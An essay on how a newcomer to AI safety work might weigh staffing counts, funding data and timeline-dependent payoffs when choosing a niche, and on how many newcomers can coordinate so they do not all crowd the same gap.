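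About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, according to a rough public count. Around 600 did technical work, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which mainly test existing models, had about 100 technical staff between them. The listed groups working on agent foundations had fewer than ten.

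That looks like a large gap in slow, theoretical research, but the totals depend heavily on who is counted. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people, in some sense, work on improving models by adjusting their outputs, mostly in AI companies' training teams. The staff count includes only 85 technical workers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Adding the missing people could almost double the technical total, and most of them would be doing work that is useful soon.

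Grants are easier to track. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for public funding proposals, lists 13 funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, and a little over half comes from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice, but a small actor will probably learn more from Coefficient Giving's plans than from any other funder's.

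These figures also go out of date quickly. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated that the first round of Lightcone Commons, which pools money from several donors, would give away about $20 million. By November the estimate was $45 million.

### Why it is hard to sort work by date

One project can serve several timelines. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a program run by Pivotal, whose fellows range from an 18-year-old undergraduate to an engineer with 20 years' experience. The engineer could be working at an AI company within months, while the undergraduate may do her best work in the 2040s, so counting places on the program wouldn't show how to divide them between short and long timelines.

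A small actor also can't tell from a grant's speed which timeline it serves. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants, decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, but a grant made that quickly can still pay for the start of a long career.

One way to handle such overlaps is to give a range of funding for each cause, as *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) does for the 2025 grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The minimum includes only organizations that clearly worked mainly on the cause, and the maximum includes every organization that did some work on it. The range for AI was narrow, from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. For global catastrophic risks other than AI and biological threats, it ran from $30,000 to $292,000, almost a tenfold difference.

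Someone could sort grants by payoff date in the same way. The result would probably be least certain for the smallest categories, where a newcomer hopes to find a gap. In the earlier example of a field of 1,000 workers, 100 people work on long timelines and 300 on medium ones. If another 200 people's work also helped on long timelines, the true long-timeline total would be 300. One more worker there would then be worth 0.001 instead of 0.003, and the newcomer should choose medium timelines.

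*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a website by Arb Research, describes how each research agenda would help and estimates how many people work on it. This makes it a good starting point for anyone who wants to add estimates of when each agenda would produce useful results. Some areas, however, look neglected only because the review doesn't cover them. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work but admits that it mostly captured research that is easy to describe and publish. It also left out policy and strategy.

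### Starting from a project

A small actor can take the few projects it might realistically do and estimate how useful each would be if AI arrived in each range of dates, without having to sort the whole field.

Suppose an engineer is choosing between testing safeguards on current models and advising a middle-power government. The table shows invented estimates of the share of its full value each job would keep in each timeline range. The last column is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the value of one more worker in that range from the earlier example (0.0005 for short timelines, 0.00133 for medium and 0.003 for long).

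| Job | Short | Medium | Long | Expected value of a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing safeguards | 100% | 50% | 20% | 0.0018 |
| Advising a government | 10% | 80% | 60% | 0.0029 |

Advising looks better, mainly because too few people work on long timelines. But if she is more than 1.65 times as productive at testing as at advising, she should test safeguards. Many specialists have a larger advantage than that, so a gap in the field often shouldn't change what they do.

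She also needs to estimate who else is doing the same work. She can list the organizations, look up their staff and ask what each is planning. She should then allow for growth, since the number of technical AI safety workers has risen by about 21% a year since 2010. A niche with eight people today would have about 54 in ten years if it grew at that rate.

Next she should ask funders and hiring managers what they turn down, and why. A rejection may be weak evidence of low quality. According to Manifund, the grant program grantmaking.ai gave its first $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. A list of those projects might be a better guide to useful work than any staff count.

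Other projects may never have reached a funder. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and the Astralis Foundation, which funds work in Asia and Europe, doesn't take unsolicited requests. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and check opportunities. A recruiting post may overstate the shortage, but if this one is even roughly right, a niche may be unfunded only because nobody has had time to examine it.

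Funders' reasons for refusing a project matter more than the number of refusals. If they say nobody good has applied, a newcomer has reason to apply. If they say they funded it twice and it failed, the newcomer should talk to the people who tried. If several funders independently think the project would do harm, the newcomer should probably drop it.

Work in a niche also needs a minimum amount of money or people to be useful. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new AI safety organizations, offers funding starting at $200,000, while BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 to start a new project or organization. A lone researcher can write a report with BlueDot's funding but can't run an institute that needs 12 people. If the institute already has ten people, though, the next two may add far more value than anyone who joined earlier.

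Finally, the newcomer should compare the niche with her next-best option and choose it only if it looks clearly better, because someone who examines many niches will tend to pick one she has overrated. Suppose six projects are each worth 1, and her estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the best-looking project will seem worth about 1.6. If she already has a solid offer worth 1.2, she would turn it down for a project worth 1.

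### Six places to look

The payoff lags below are rough estimates, and none of these niches is certainly neglected.

Building a safety research community in China could take ten years or more, but China may have more influence on AI by then. Some groups are already working there. Concordia AI has worked on the problem since 2020 and had about eight relevant staff in 2025, and Yaodong Yang leads a research group at Peking University. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes a growing academic safety scene in China, although Chinese companies often don't try to make their models safe.

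Outsiders may be right to stay away, because they can't easily judge the research and their money could make its recipients look suspect at home. People who rely on lists in English may also think the niche is emptier than it is. A Mandarin speaker with colleagues in Beijing has much less reason to stay away than a foundation in London does.

Policy work outside the United States and China can produce results within a year or two where a regulator already has powers, but may take five to ten years where a government has to create one. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, wrote that on 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office would become the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over the most advanced AI. Astralis has funded the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR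 AI Safety Fund in Berlin in September, with €50 million to spend over three to seven years and no geographic focus.

The main doubt is whether these governments can affect AI built elsewhere. They can regulate products sold in their markets, but a company in California could still develop a dangerous system and use it internally. Funding is also growing, so last year's figures may overstate the gap. Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months and planned to raise about $100 million in 2026 for its work in Asia and Europe.

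The delay between reaching students and their starting work varies widely. A 16-year-old who gets interested in 2026 might graduate in 2032 and finish a doctorate around 2037, while a final-year undergraduate could start work next summer. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* rates outreach to high-school and college students as much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027. Early-career training as a whole doesn't look neglected. By November 2026, BlueDot had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, nearly all of it that year.

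Small actors may find more room in work aimed at long timelines, since the Future of Life Institute has paused applications for its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the program. But the people best able to teach students are often the ones companies and governments need most, and mentoring teenagers takes time away from their work on safeguards for next year.

Supporting early-career political candidates is slower still. Someone who won a seat in a US state legislature in 2028 might reach Congress in the 2030s and have real power over AI policy in the 2040s. Forethought favors this on longer timelines but offers no track record for it. Most candidates lose, and winners may lose interest in AI. If a tenth of candidates win a first seat, a fifth of those reach Congress and half of those still care about AI safety, a donor has to back about 100 candidates to get one member of Congress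 who cares about AI safety. It could easily be better to wait and support legislators who have already shown an interest in AI.

Human intelligence amplification means making people better thinkers, in the hope that they would handle AI more wisely. Some forms could help quickly, such as AI tools that assist human intelligence, which Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, lists among his priorities. SFF also set aside $2–4 million in 2026 for human self-enhancement and empowerment, with recommendations due in November. Reproductive technology, the subject of the Reproductive Frontiers Summit scheduled for June 2026 in Berkeley, is far slower because a child born in 2028 won't turn 20 until 2048.

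Ord gives less than an even chance that transformative AI will take that long. Hardly anyone in AI safety appears to work on reproductive technology, which raises the marginal value of working on it, but that may be because most people in the field think it will come too late. It would also raise ethical objections, and a public fight over them could harm the rest of the field.

The last niche is ready-to-use plans for very early arrival, which could be useful within months. A particular plan can be missing even when many people already work on that range of dates. For example, SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections in which leading AI companies help check one another for security risks before releasing models.

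A plan needs someone with the authority to carry it out, though, and company staff know more about their own systems than any outsider does. An outsider should therefore find a reader inside a company or government before writing a plan. She also needs funding quickly, because a three-month wait for a grant starting in November 2026 would use up about a fifth of the time left before the end of 2027.

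### When everyone fills the same gap

A procedure that works for one newcomer can fail if hundreds follow it at once. Suppose 500 newcomers see the figures from the earlier example, with 600 people on short timelines, 300 on medium and 100 on long. Each correctly works out that one more person would do the most good on long timelines, and they all go there. Long timelines now have 600 people and medium ones still have 300, so the next worker would be worth more on medium timelines (0.00133) than on long ones (0.0005).

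The table compares ways the 500 could choose. The last column gives the increase in the field's total expected value, calculated with the same probabilities and logarithmic returns as before.

| How the 500 choose | Added to short / medium / long | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All take the option that looks best | 0 / 0 / 500 | 0.538 |
| Split equally | 167 / 167 / 167 | 0.545 |
| Spread in proportion to the value of one more worker | 52 / 138 / 310 | 0.600 |
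| Choose in two waves of 250, with a new count in between | 0 / 250 / 250 | 0.618 |
| Best possible division | 0 / 214 / 286 | 0.621 |

Overshooting costs 13% of the possible gain, which is a real loss but not a disaster.

Old figures make the problem worse. If another 500 people used the original count, long timelines would have 1,100 people and medium ones would still have 300. With an updated count, they would all choose medium timelines, leaving the field at 600, 800 and 600, which is the ideal division in this example. But that correction may take years, and AI could arrive first.

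### Announcing plans and taking turns

Newcomers could avoid most overshooting by announcing their plans before they commit. Manifund already requires public proposals. Small funders can also publish their plans. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, for example, describes the niche the new fund is meant to fill and the subjects it won't support. A commenter on Ord's essay proposed a shared statement of the community's strategy, with estimates from various respected sources that the public could easily explore. The statement would be much more useful for choosing a timeline if it also showed when work is expected to produce results.

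However, announcing a plan takes little effort, and some people will change their minds. If 286 newcomers say they will work on long timelines and a third never start, only 191 will arrive, and the area will be left understaffed by everyone who stayed away to avoid crowding it. An announcement should therefore expire after a few months unless its author renews it.

Taking turns works even better in the example, and two turns get more than 99% of the possible gain. Fellowships and grant rounds already admit people in groups, so nobody needs to arrange a queue of 500 people. Pivotal was recruiting its seventh cohort, and Lightcone Commons is aiming for monthly rounds. Organizers could publish what the last group did after the program or grant round before the next group chooses. Waiting for a turn matters most for short timelines, where someone with a good project should usually start at once.

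### Spreading choices in proportion to value

When people can't see one another's plans, they can still avoid all making the same choice. Gavin and Jan, in *We can do better than argmax* (2022), criticize a habit they see in effective altruism of ranking the options and sending everyone to the top one. Mathematicians call picking the top option "argmax". Gavin and Jan recommend that the community use something closer to "softmax", which gives each option a share of

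exp(*v*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/*T*),

where *v*ᵢ is the estimated value of option i and *T* is a "temperature". At a very high temperature every option gets the same share, and as the temperature falls towards zero the best option gets everything. They suggest starting high, when little is known, and lowering the temperature as the community learns.

The proportional rule in the table is a simpler version of the same idea and needs no temperature. It achieves about 97% of the possible gain. Softmax does slightly worse in this example but still better than argmax. With values in thousandths and a temperature of 2, softmax assigns 83 people to short timelines, 126 to medium and 291 to long, for a gain of 0.588.

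A LessWrong reader of *We can do better than argmax* objected that in most cases diminishing returns are enough to explain why people should spread out. That is true here, since the best division in the table doesn't depend on uncertainty about the headcounts. But Gavin and Jan also argue for spreading out because nobody knows all the options. A few people trying unfashionable projects may find one that belongs at the top of the list, which a community that always funds the current favorite would miss.

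Choosing at random in these proportions makes sense when many people are responding to the same figures. If the newcomer in the example is the only one, it gives her an expected value of about 0.0023, compared with 0.003 for choosing long timelines. Gavin and Jan accept that argmax works for one additional researcher, provided that the estimates aren't changing fast and the options are well understood. So before choosing, she should find out whether many others are about to move, perhaps because a large funder has just called for proposals or a popular essay has described the same gap.

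If many people are moving at once, comparative advantage can decide who goes elsewhere, so they don't have to draw lots. One commenter worried that readers would take the essay as proof that fewer people should work on AI alignment, when he thought too few did. People could misuse the argument about timelines in the same way. The rule may call for 138 people on medium timelines, but that doesn't justify a 139th who simply enjoys the work.

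Gavin and Jan also warn against "flickering", which is switching between two nearly equal options with each piece of news. They have seen people lose years this way. Suppose a researcher has five working years left before the date she is planning for, and changing niche would take one of them. The new niche has to be at least 25% more valuable per year to make up for the lost year. A few more long-timeline researchers will rarely make that much difference.
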